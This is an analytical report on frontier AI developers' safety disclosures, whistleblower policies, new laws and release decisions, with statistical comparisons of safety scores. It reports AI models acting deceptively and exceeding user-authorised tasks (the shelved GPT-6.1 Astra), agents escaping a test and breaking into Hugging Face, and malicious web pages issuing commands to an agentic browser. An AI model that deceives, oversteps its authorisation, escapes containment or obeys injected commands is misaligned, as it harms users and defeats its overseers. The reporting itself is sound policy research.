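In the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies disclosed some practices they had not made public. Z.ai reported that it had tested its ability to replace a model worldwide within 12 hours, held a live emergency drill and set up round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. These preparations are useful for the models on its own service. OpenAI said it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it would aim to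 share relevant information with governments in such a case, where appropriate.

Survey answers are hard to check. For example, Google DeepMind described its safety framework as fully implemented, but the Institute's grading sheet lists implementation as still in progress, and outsiders can't determine which is right.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may learn of a safety problem long before it appears in a public document. Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute scored, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy. The institute used public documents and survey answers to score each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, taken mostly from international standards.

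| Company | Overall | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Oversight of the system | AI-specific provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
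| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind scores almost as high as Anthropic without having published its whistleblowing policy, because it described the policy in the survey. The zeros are harder to interpret because Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so either could have an undisclosed internal policy. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but has not published the details.

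The leading policies have different gaps. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days, while Anthropic got no credit for setting such a deadline. Anthropic protects employees who report that the company has deceived regulators, outside evaluators or the public, but OpenAI scored 2 out of 10 on that point. No company got credit for monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends.

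A company with a good whistleblowing policy may still mistreat people who speak out. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine under an emergency arbitration ruling each time she promotes the book or disparages the company. Alibaba's code of ethics forbids retaliation, but in 2021 the company dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault.

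### Safety information about AI agents

Agents can do harm directly, for instance by sending a payment or deleting files, so tests of the underlying model may miss risks from its tools and permissions. Staufer and colleagues searched for public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025, using 45 fields for each agent. Eight of the fields concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields were empty.

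Developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had safety documentation written specifically for them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four are American, as are the three agents with documented outside testing.

American developers as a group were still not very open. They made 21 of the agents, while Chinese companies made five and companies elsewhere made four. The American developers had published no test results for at least 16 of their 21 agents. For example, Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks with very little supervision. Yet security researchers had shown that malicious web pages could give it commands. Many makers of business software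 treat safety as a matter of data security and leave other safeguards to their customers.

The gap between countries is clearer for general policies. One of the five Chinese agents had a published safety or trust framework, compared with 14 of the other 25. The exception was Z.ai, although the Future of Life Institute lists it as having no framework. Staufer and colleagues probably counted broader statements of principle, while the Institute looked for a policy on severe risks.

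### What the law now requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to disclose safety information. Under each law, developers must publish some of this information and report some only to officials.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California |
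| What the public gets | A summary of the training data; where necessary, summaries of code signatories' risk frameworks and model reports | A safety framework, and a report on risk assessments and outside evaluators with each new frontier model | A similar framework and similar reports |
| What officials get | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
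| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code but must still obey the Act. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless a model poses systemic risk.

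The code requires signatories to include a model's system prompt and intended behaviour in the model report, which goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the code, and neither publishes its system prompts.

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Most everyday chatbot failures fall outside this definition. In California, companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

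Outsiders often cannot tell which developers these laws cover because the thresholds depend on training compute. Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least.

These duties probably explain only a small part of the differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first behaviour specifications in 2023 and 2024 respectively, before any of the laws applied, and no law requires one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all appear large enough to fall under the main Californian duties, yet their disclosures vary widely. Mistral is based in the EU and has signed the code, but it publishes less about risk than most of its American competitors.

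Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that did not. This is weak evidence that the code made them more open, because the researchers assessed flagship models from May 2025, before the Act's duties began. Companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

The law's effect is clearer in the minimum that companies do. California requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, with monthly updates on the investigation. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a channel for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", the wording of the Californian statute. Anthropic's compliance document for the Californian and European rules explains how the company will identify and report incidents. If the laws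 work as intended, the weakest American companies should improve first, while voluntary disclosures continue to distinguish the leaders from the rest.

### Reports that only regulators see

Chinese developers could fairly complain that these comparisons reward companies for publishing in English and ignore what others tell their regulators.

Language is the smaller problem. A Chinese-speaking member of Wan and colleagues' team assessed non-English documents, and two native Chinese speakers checked Staufer and colleagues' coverage of safety frameworks, including those available only in Mandarin. When Wan's team ran its AI agent on Alibaba, the agent still found relevant information on 16 indicators that the human researchers had overlooked. But it also found 8 to 17 such indicators for each of the other companies it examined, so these omissions are not limited to Chinese firms.

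The point about private reporting is stronger. Besides filing security assessments, Chinese companies must remove unlawful content, correct the model that produced it and report it to the authorities. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese developers may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. However, the Future of Life Institute points out that the duty to report unlawful content is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. A company could meet that duty without telling anyone whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

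Western companies report privately too. European model reports and Californian incident reports go to officials, and OpenAI says that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings confidential. Scores that leave out private reports therefore understate what many companies disclose, and outsiders don't know which company's score is most affected. It could be Mistral's, since Mistral may have given the AI Office documents that it has never published.

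A low score fairly measures what the public can check, but it does not prove that a developer hides its risks from everyone. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. A developer can still publicly disclose that it made a report, along with the date, the recipient and the risks covered. Z.ai partly did this when it told the Institute about its emergency contacts with government agencies.

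## Delaying, restricting or withholding a release

Disclosing a risk does not by itself reduce it. A developer that finds a serious danger in a new model can limit the release in several ways, which the table lists from least to most restrictive for the public.

| Option | What the public can use | What protection remains if the weights later become public |
|---|---|---|
| Removing risky training data | The model, without some of its skills | The skills stay missing until someone trains them back in |
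| Vetted access | A weaker version or nothing, while approved organisations use the full model | None |
| Delay | Nothing or only a service at first, then everything | Any fixes that the developer or outsiders made in the meantime |
| Keeping weights closed | The model, through a service the developer can monitor | None |
| Not releasing | Nothing | None |

Filtering training data may be the most durable option for an open-weight developer, although it is also the mildest. Vetting users is stricter but stops working once the weights are released.

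### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The British and American assessment published four days earlier had found that the model had weak safeguards but was well behind the best closed models at hacking, so Moonshot may have considered the risk acceptable.

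Moonshot was more careful with its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 24 October it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says the company removed cybersecurity-related data from the training material and from the simulated tasks in which the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without reducing its general programming skill.

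On Moonshot's internal test of those abilities, the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering. The previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points from what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than the model it replaced. Filtering may not be able to achieve much more without making the model worse at programming, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

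Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of cyber capabilities. This standard is lenient if closed models count toward that limit, because a model could be weaker than the best closed models and still be the most powerful hacking tool that anyone can download and run without supervision.

Moonshot was due to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until then. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on that date. Outsiders can now measure how well the filtered model hacks, but they cannot confirm the 9.5-point reduction without the unfiltered version.

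Filtering training data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because restoring a missing hacking skill requires suitable tasks to train on and more computing power than removing refusals. However, Maier believes that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably retains whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking.

### Vetted access to Claude Mythos

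Anthropic restricted its Mythos model after using it to find long-standing vulnerabilities in widely used software, including OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to trusted organisations so they could strengthen their defences. It then developed a version with reduced abilities for the public.

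Anthropic made this decision itself and set no public end date. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic can keep this rule in place because it holds the models' weights.

The model was only part of what made the discoveries possible. Webster notes that a skilled security team carried out the search with Anthropic's computing resources. An ordinary criminal with access to Mythos would probably have found less, although a hostile government might have matched Anthropic's team.

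Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Axios reports that guardrails on leading American models blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Vetting can avoid this problem if defenders register before an attack, but many small organisations will not have done so.

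### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the model's weights because of its hacking ability. In the model card, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the later stages of training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, had not intended it to improve so much at exploiting them.

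Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It also reported that successes rose from 39 to 130 on another set of 869 attack tasks with a six-hour limit.

Z.ai promised a staged release. Selected security partners would evaluate the model first in controlled settings, wider access would follow, and Z.ai would publish the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. But on the day of the announcement, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model (*GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*). The delay therefore mainly affected the weights, which came out on 28 August, 14 days after the announcement. Z.ai monitored use on its own platforms by classifying requests with software and checking the model's written reasoning.

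The 14-day wait for GLM-5.3's weights was 11 days longer than the wait for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai gave to subscribers on 13 June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, and released publicly three days later. But it was only three days longer than Moonshot's apparently routine gap of 11 days between service and weights for both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Z.ai's delay was for safety. Lambert estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic typically take months to release a finished model, partly because of testing, whereas Z.ai takes days. Companies that always test for months may get less credit for caution than one that announces a two-week delay.

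The delay gave Z.ai time to find and fix weaknesses. Two discussion threads about GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face are titled "More refusals than 5.2" and "Safety Maxxed to oblivion", which is weak evidence that the company made the model more cautious. In principle, the evaluation could also have led Z.ai to cancel the release, but the company had announced the two-week timetable in advance and kept to it, which suggests that it expected to publish. The model card gives detailed hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation.

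Defenders also gained time. Z.ai opened a scanning service for software projects on the day of the announcement. According to Axios, the company says GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Two weeks is a short time to repair a thousand serious flaws, and users then have to install the repairs.

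Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Hugging Face has recorded 410,074 downloads of the model in one month, probably including many repeated and automated ones. Other people have uploaded 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and three versions with further training. The vetting and monitoring on Z.ai's service do not apply to any of these copies.

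Lambert argues that safeguards of this kind barely matter because another developer would soon release a similar model even if Z.ai did not. This argument is persuasive about vetting and monitoring but less so about repairs, because a flaw fixed in August stays fixed, whoever downloads GLM-5.3 later. The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on how many flaws defenders repaired during those two weeks.

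Two more weeks would add little to the existing lag between open-weight and closed models. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so two weeks would lengthen it by about 7% to 12%.

In a July interview with Cheung and Wang, a senior engineer at Z.ai gave a different defence of open release, saying that most people lack the computing power to run such models on a scale that would threaten China's national security. That may be true of a large campaign, but a smaller attack needs far less computing power, and an attacker can rent the hardware. The British institute's $46 attack on a simulated network used GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3.

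Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 to everyone, although it scored nearly as well on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for organisations it trusted. Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and American government testers measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The two figures come from different set-ups, and Z.ai's appears to give slightly higher scores, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher on it than in the government testers' set-up.

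Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the larger model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Flash has 320 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence. If Flash shares much of the larger model's hacking ability, the delay gave less protection than it appeared to.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

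OpenAI was concerned about the model's own conduct, whereas Anthropic, Z.ai and Moonshot were worried about what people might do with their models. Vetting users would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because the model could still have given an honest customer a deceptive answer or exceeded its instructions as an agent.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The decision seems to have left customers without a new flagship for only a month or two. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

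Withholding a model is the strongest of the five options but also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can test the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot published, but only OpenAI and those it gave access to know how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. A developer might also shelve other models without telling anyone, so some of the most cautious decisions are probably missing from the public record.

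### When a government decides

In June 2026 the US government limited access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 altogether, presumably because it had no quick way to check users' citizenship. The suspension was temporary, and by mid-August Lambert counted Fable 5 among the leading public American models.

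The order also gave a competitor an opening. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the next day, a Saturday, and Interconnects interpreted the unusual timing as marketing. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said in the launch statement that "high walls" must never enclose the path to human-level AI (Invezz, *China's GLM-5.2 explained*, 2026). A restriction on closed models may therefore push some users towards models that no government or company can switch off.

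The American government now reviews frontier models as part of their release, according to Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). This will make it harder to credit an American company for a delay, since officials may have asked for it.

China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing overseas access to their most advanced models. Reuters reported the talks in early July 2026. The most restrictive option was to bar public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This suggests the ministry was at least as concerned about losing valuable technology as about misuse.

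The talks did not produce an immediate ban. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's in August. Webster argues that the government could have stopped such releases by legal or other means, and evidently did not consider the risk of the models released by mid-August unacceptable. Officials may also believe they have time, because if leading American models are about six months ahead, any new danger should appear in the United States first.

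Some Chinese scholars want firmer rules. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would register basic open-source technology with a regulator. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Huang Li wants to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find system vulnerabilities. Neither proposal was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August.

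In October the Chinese government proposed rules that would ban the export of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, according to InternetUA. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If such rules take effect, a Chinese company's decision to keep a model in China will be weaker evidence of its own caution.

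### Telling caution from commerce and compulsion

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives directly. But caution is the most likely explanation for a release decision if the company departed from its usual practice, named a specific risk at the time, was free to decide otherwise, and gave something up as a result.

| Episode | Departure from usual practice | Risk the company named | Free to decide otherwise | Likely cost |
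|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered training data | Yes | Cyberattacks | Probably | Weaker at security work |
| Claude Mythos, vetted access | Yes | Cyberattacks | Apparently | Lost sales of the full model |
| GLM-5.3, two-week delay | Yes | Cyberattacks | Probably | Small, since subscribers could already use it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | Yes | Failed alignment tests | Apparently | A month or two without a new flagship |
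| Claude Fable 5, suspended | Yes | None of its own; the government cited national security | No | Lost sales |
| Qwen4-Max, closed weights | No | None for closing the weights | Probably | Perhaps none; it may raise revenue |

How much a developer gives up by holding back a model is the most useful of these measures because it is the hardest to fake. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is strong but not conclusive evidence of caution. A model that deceives its users and ignores the limits they set is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons alone.

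It is harder to judge what a developer loses by announcing a danger, because the announcement can also be an advertisement. Z.ai published its hacking scores at the same time as its warning, and Lambert says that high benchmark scores directly affect Z.ai's share price. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos also attracted wide attention. Both companies were publicising a real ability. Anthropic had found old flaws in real software, and outside tests later confirmed Mythos Preview's skill. The evidence for GLM-5.3 is largely Z.ai's own scores, although engineers at Vercel, a web hosting company, also tested it and thought it would be useful for defence.

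Government pressure may have influenced the Chinese companies' decisions. Z.ai had attended the ministry's talks before it delayed GLM-5.3, and officials may have encouraged it to be careful. Moonshot announced its filtering about a week after the draft export controls came out. Filtering has to happen during training, so Moonshot must have started before the draft was public, but it may have known the controls were coming. There is no record of either company receiving an order like the one Anthropic received, so voluntary caution is the better explanation for now.

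Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed looks mainly commercial. It had already offered Qwen 3 Max and the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only as a service, and Webster thinks the most likely reason for the Qwen 3.6 decision was commercial. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so it has the computing capacity to serve customers and can sell them other services. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers put more emphasis on revenue from the service. Both earlier closed models came out before the ministry's talks became public, so the pattern can be explained without government pressure. Alibaba's filtering of Qwen4-Max's training data was a separate and more cautious decision.

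Restrictive licences need the same scrutiny. Kimi K3's weights came with one, and Webster reports that Moonshot sought a share of the revenue from companies that host its models, which is a commercial condition. The security review in GLM-5.3's licence applies only to very large companies. A small hosting company could expose the public to the same risks, so the rule does more to restrain large competitors than to prevent misuse.

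Commercial interests can also explain why a developer publishes its weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. Li Zixuan, who directs Z.ai's product strategy, said the company had to be open to enter the American market because customers there do not accept a Chinese company's API. Keeping GLM-5.3 closed would therefore have cost Z.ai far more than closing Qwen4-Max cost Alibaba. A two-week delay from Z.ai may reflect more concern about risk than a permanently closed model from Alibaba, even though the delay protects the public less.

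## Whether ownership predicts safety practice

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the five American companies average 1.78 points, while the others (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) average 0.64. This difference by nationality is the most obvious pattern in the scores, so anyone who thinks ownership matters has to rule out nationality as the explanation.

### The American lead

One way to check whether chance could produce this gap is to keep the nine scores fixed and shuffle the labels. The number of ways to pick five companies out of nine is

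9! / (5! × 4!) = 126.

Only three of the 126 groups average at least as high as the American group. One is the American group itself, and the other two are formed by replacing xAI (0.65) with Z.ai (0.88) or Alibaba (0.87). If nationality had nothing to do with the scores, a random group of five would average this high about 2.4% of the time. Counting equally large gaps in the opposite direction raises the figure to 4.8%.

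These percentages do not prove that nationality matters, because the Future of Life Institute did not choose the companies at random. Mistral is the only European company, so its score alone represents Europe. Adding a careful Korean developer or another careless American one could noticeably change the result.

Three companies also account for most of the gap between American and non-American developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, and the other six companies average 0.75. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, only 0.35 points above the four non-American companies. Three of the 15 possible pairs from those six companies average at least 0.99, so chance could easily explain that lead.

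In the December 2025 edition, the lead outside the top three was even smaller, with Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scoring between 0.98 and 1.17. The American scores in 2026 range from 0.65 to 2.66, so nationality is a poor guide to whether a company scores like Anthropic or like xAI.

### Other ways to divide the nine companies

If researchers code all the American flagships as closed and all the others as open-weight, the closed group and the American group contain the same companies. Their averages are therefore identical, and no statistical method can separate the effects of country and release mode in that sample.

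That coding is wrong for Alibaba, because the Institute assessed Qwen 3.5 Max, a closed model. Meta is harder to classify because its current flagship, Muse Spark, is closed, but the company developed many of its practices while its flagships were open-weight. The table shows the results with Alibaba moved to the closed group, and then with Meta also moved to the open-weight group. It also divides the companies by legal form, state backing and whether they answered the Institute's survey.

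| Higher-scoring group | Its average | Average of the rest | Gap (before rounding the averages) | Groups of the same size that score at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 3 of 126 (2.4%) |
| Six closed developers, including Alibaba | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 3 of 84 (3.6%) |
| Five closed developers, including Alibaba but not Meta | 1.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 8 of 126 (6.3%) |
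| Two public benefit corporations | 2.47 | 0.93 | 1.54 | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| Seven companies without state backing | 1.47 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |
| Five companies that answered the survey | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1 of 126 (0.8%) |

Recoding both companies weakens the link between closed release and high scores, and it allows comparisons within countries. In China, Alibaba scores 0.20 points above the average of Z.ai and DeepSeek. In the United States, the four closed developers average 0.58 points more than Meta. The gaps between countries are larger. The closed American developers average 1.03 points more than Alibaba, and Meta scores 0.76 points above the average of the other open-weight developers. Under this coding, country seems to matter more than release mode, but each comparison depends on a single company, either Meta or Alibaba.

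Legal form separates the scores about as cleanly as nationality does, since the only public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, have the two highest scores. The Index gives some credit for legal structure, but too little to explain a gap of 1.54 points. Being publicly listed makes no visible difference. Google DeepMind's parent, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai are all listed, and the four developers average 1.27, the same as the average for all nine companies.

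The survey has the most impressive figure in the table, but answering a questionnaire does not make a company's models safer. Anyone who tries enough ways of grouping the developers will find some patterns that would rarely occur by chance, so the percentages are most useful for ruling out weak patterns.

State backing is only weakly related to scores. Z.ai and Mistral, the two state-backed companies, average 0.61, while the other two non-American companies average 0.67. The Index includes no state-run developer, so it provides no evidence about outright state ownership.

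The 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments include one state-run institute, Abu Dhabi's TII. Twelve signatories have published a full safety framework, and at least nine of those are American. If the 12 were a random selection, the 11 American signatories would account for nine or more about 4% of the time, and the four state-linked signatories would account for one or none about 15% of the time. Nationality again stands out more than ownership, but one institute is too small a sample to generalize about state-run developers.

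### Larger samples

No published study appears to test statistically whether ownership or legal form predicts safety practice. The closest is the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.), which compares average scores for several types of company but does not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

The reported average is 46.4 out of 100 for established, publicly traded companies and 35.6 for startups. The figure for listed companies excludes xAI, and without IBM's score of 95 it drops to 34, slightly below the startup average. Customer type predicted scores much better than ownership did. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers.

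Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested their flagship model's risks before release and reported the results when it came out. Two of the four published their models' weights. IBM is a listed company, AI21 Labs is an Israeli startup, and Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies with unusual legal structures. Ownership type does not explain why these four tested and reported while Google, Meta and Alibaba did not.

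*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

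The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) are listed or owned by a listed company, as are six of the ten companies below them. So 40% of listed companies and 33% of private ones were in the top six, a small difference. Forum membership is a much better predictor, though the Forum may have attracted companies that already took safety seriously.

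The study by Wang and colleagues, like the other rankings, could give a low score to a company that kept its promises but didn't publish the evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and some may have had good reasons to keep their security practices secret. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off, whereas the first group of companies had 17.

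### What else separates the groups

Several other differences between the companies could produce the pattern in the Index without any help from ownership.

Capability is probably the most important factor, because weaker models pose fewer dangers to test for. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, in some cases for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic therefore faced a decision that Mistral has probably never had to make. But capability does not explain why xAI failed, since xAI qualified for the Index without an exception. Nor does it explain missing whistleblowing policies, which a company can write however capable its models are.

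Money and staff may matter too, but comparable figures on safety budgets are scarce, so the evidence is indirect. Wan and colleagues suggest that Forum members use their greater resources to write policies on matters such as acceptable use. Still, Apple's last place in the White House study shows that wealth is not enough. Disclosure can also be inexpensive. The two companies with the highest transparency scores were IBM, which told the researchers that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million in total, and the startup Writer, which put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million. Large trials with human volunteers cost far more than documentation, so a lack of money excuses missing tests more than missing documents.

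The companies also have different legal duties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. China has no binding national rule on assessing severe risks. Shenzhen has required advance assessments of high-risk AI applications since 2022, but its regulation does not specify which risks to assess and does not apply to the three Chinese companies in the Index, which come from Beijing and Zhejiang.

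Finally, the indicators may favour American companies because the leading ones invented many of the practices the indicators measure. As a rough check, the next table converts the domain grades into points, counting every F as zero.

| Domain | American average | Average of the others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.42 |
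| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.46 |

The gap is smallest in Current Harms, the domain that relies most on outside benchmarks and least on companies' own documents. The three Chinese companies average 1.37 there, almost as much as the five American companies. About a quarter of all possible groups of five companies would match the American average. The gap is nearly four times as large in Risk Assessment, where reviewers can credit only the tests they know about. Much of the American lead may therefore come from publishing more.

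Other factors could explain the small gap in Current Harms. Chinese companies earn credit for watermarks that Chinese law requires, and reviewers marked some American companies down for incidents that harmed users. Companies that test more may also be testing for dangers that the benchmarks do not measure.

Other comparisons face the same problem. Wan and colleagues, who are based in the United States, warn that some of their indicators may reflect American ideas of accountability. Chinese companies may, for example, work with their government in other ways. Staufer and colleagues found recognised compliance standards for only one of five Chinese agents, but the standards they looked for included FedRAMP, an American government scheme for approving cloud services.

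However, American standards do not seem to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI come first. Both also led SaferAI's ranking, whose criteria come from other high-risk industries, and had consistently low risk scores in Concordia AI's tests. The bias is more likely to affect the gap between them and the Chinese companies than their order.

### Open and closed models from one company

Comparing open-weight and closed models from the same company is a better test of how release mode affects safety practice, because the owners, country and much of the staff are the same.

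*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology lab knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI still tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before publishing the weights, so open release led OpenAI to do more testing. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed about as well on the same biology test, yet the Future of Life Institute found no published biological tests by DeepSeek. Neither capability nor open weights can fully account for this difference between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

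Google's disclosures suggest the opposite. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examines the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025. For six of them, the documentation mentions choosing or filtering training data for safety. The documentation for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 covers the subject in one to three sentences each, while IBM's Granite 3.3 documentation has dedicated sections. For its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google published tests in all five areas that the Future of Life Institute checked.

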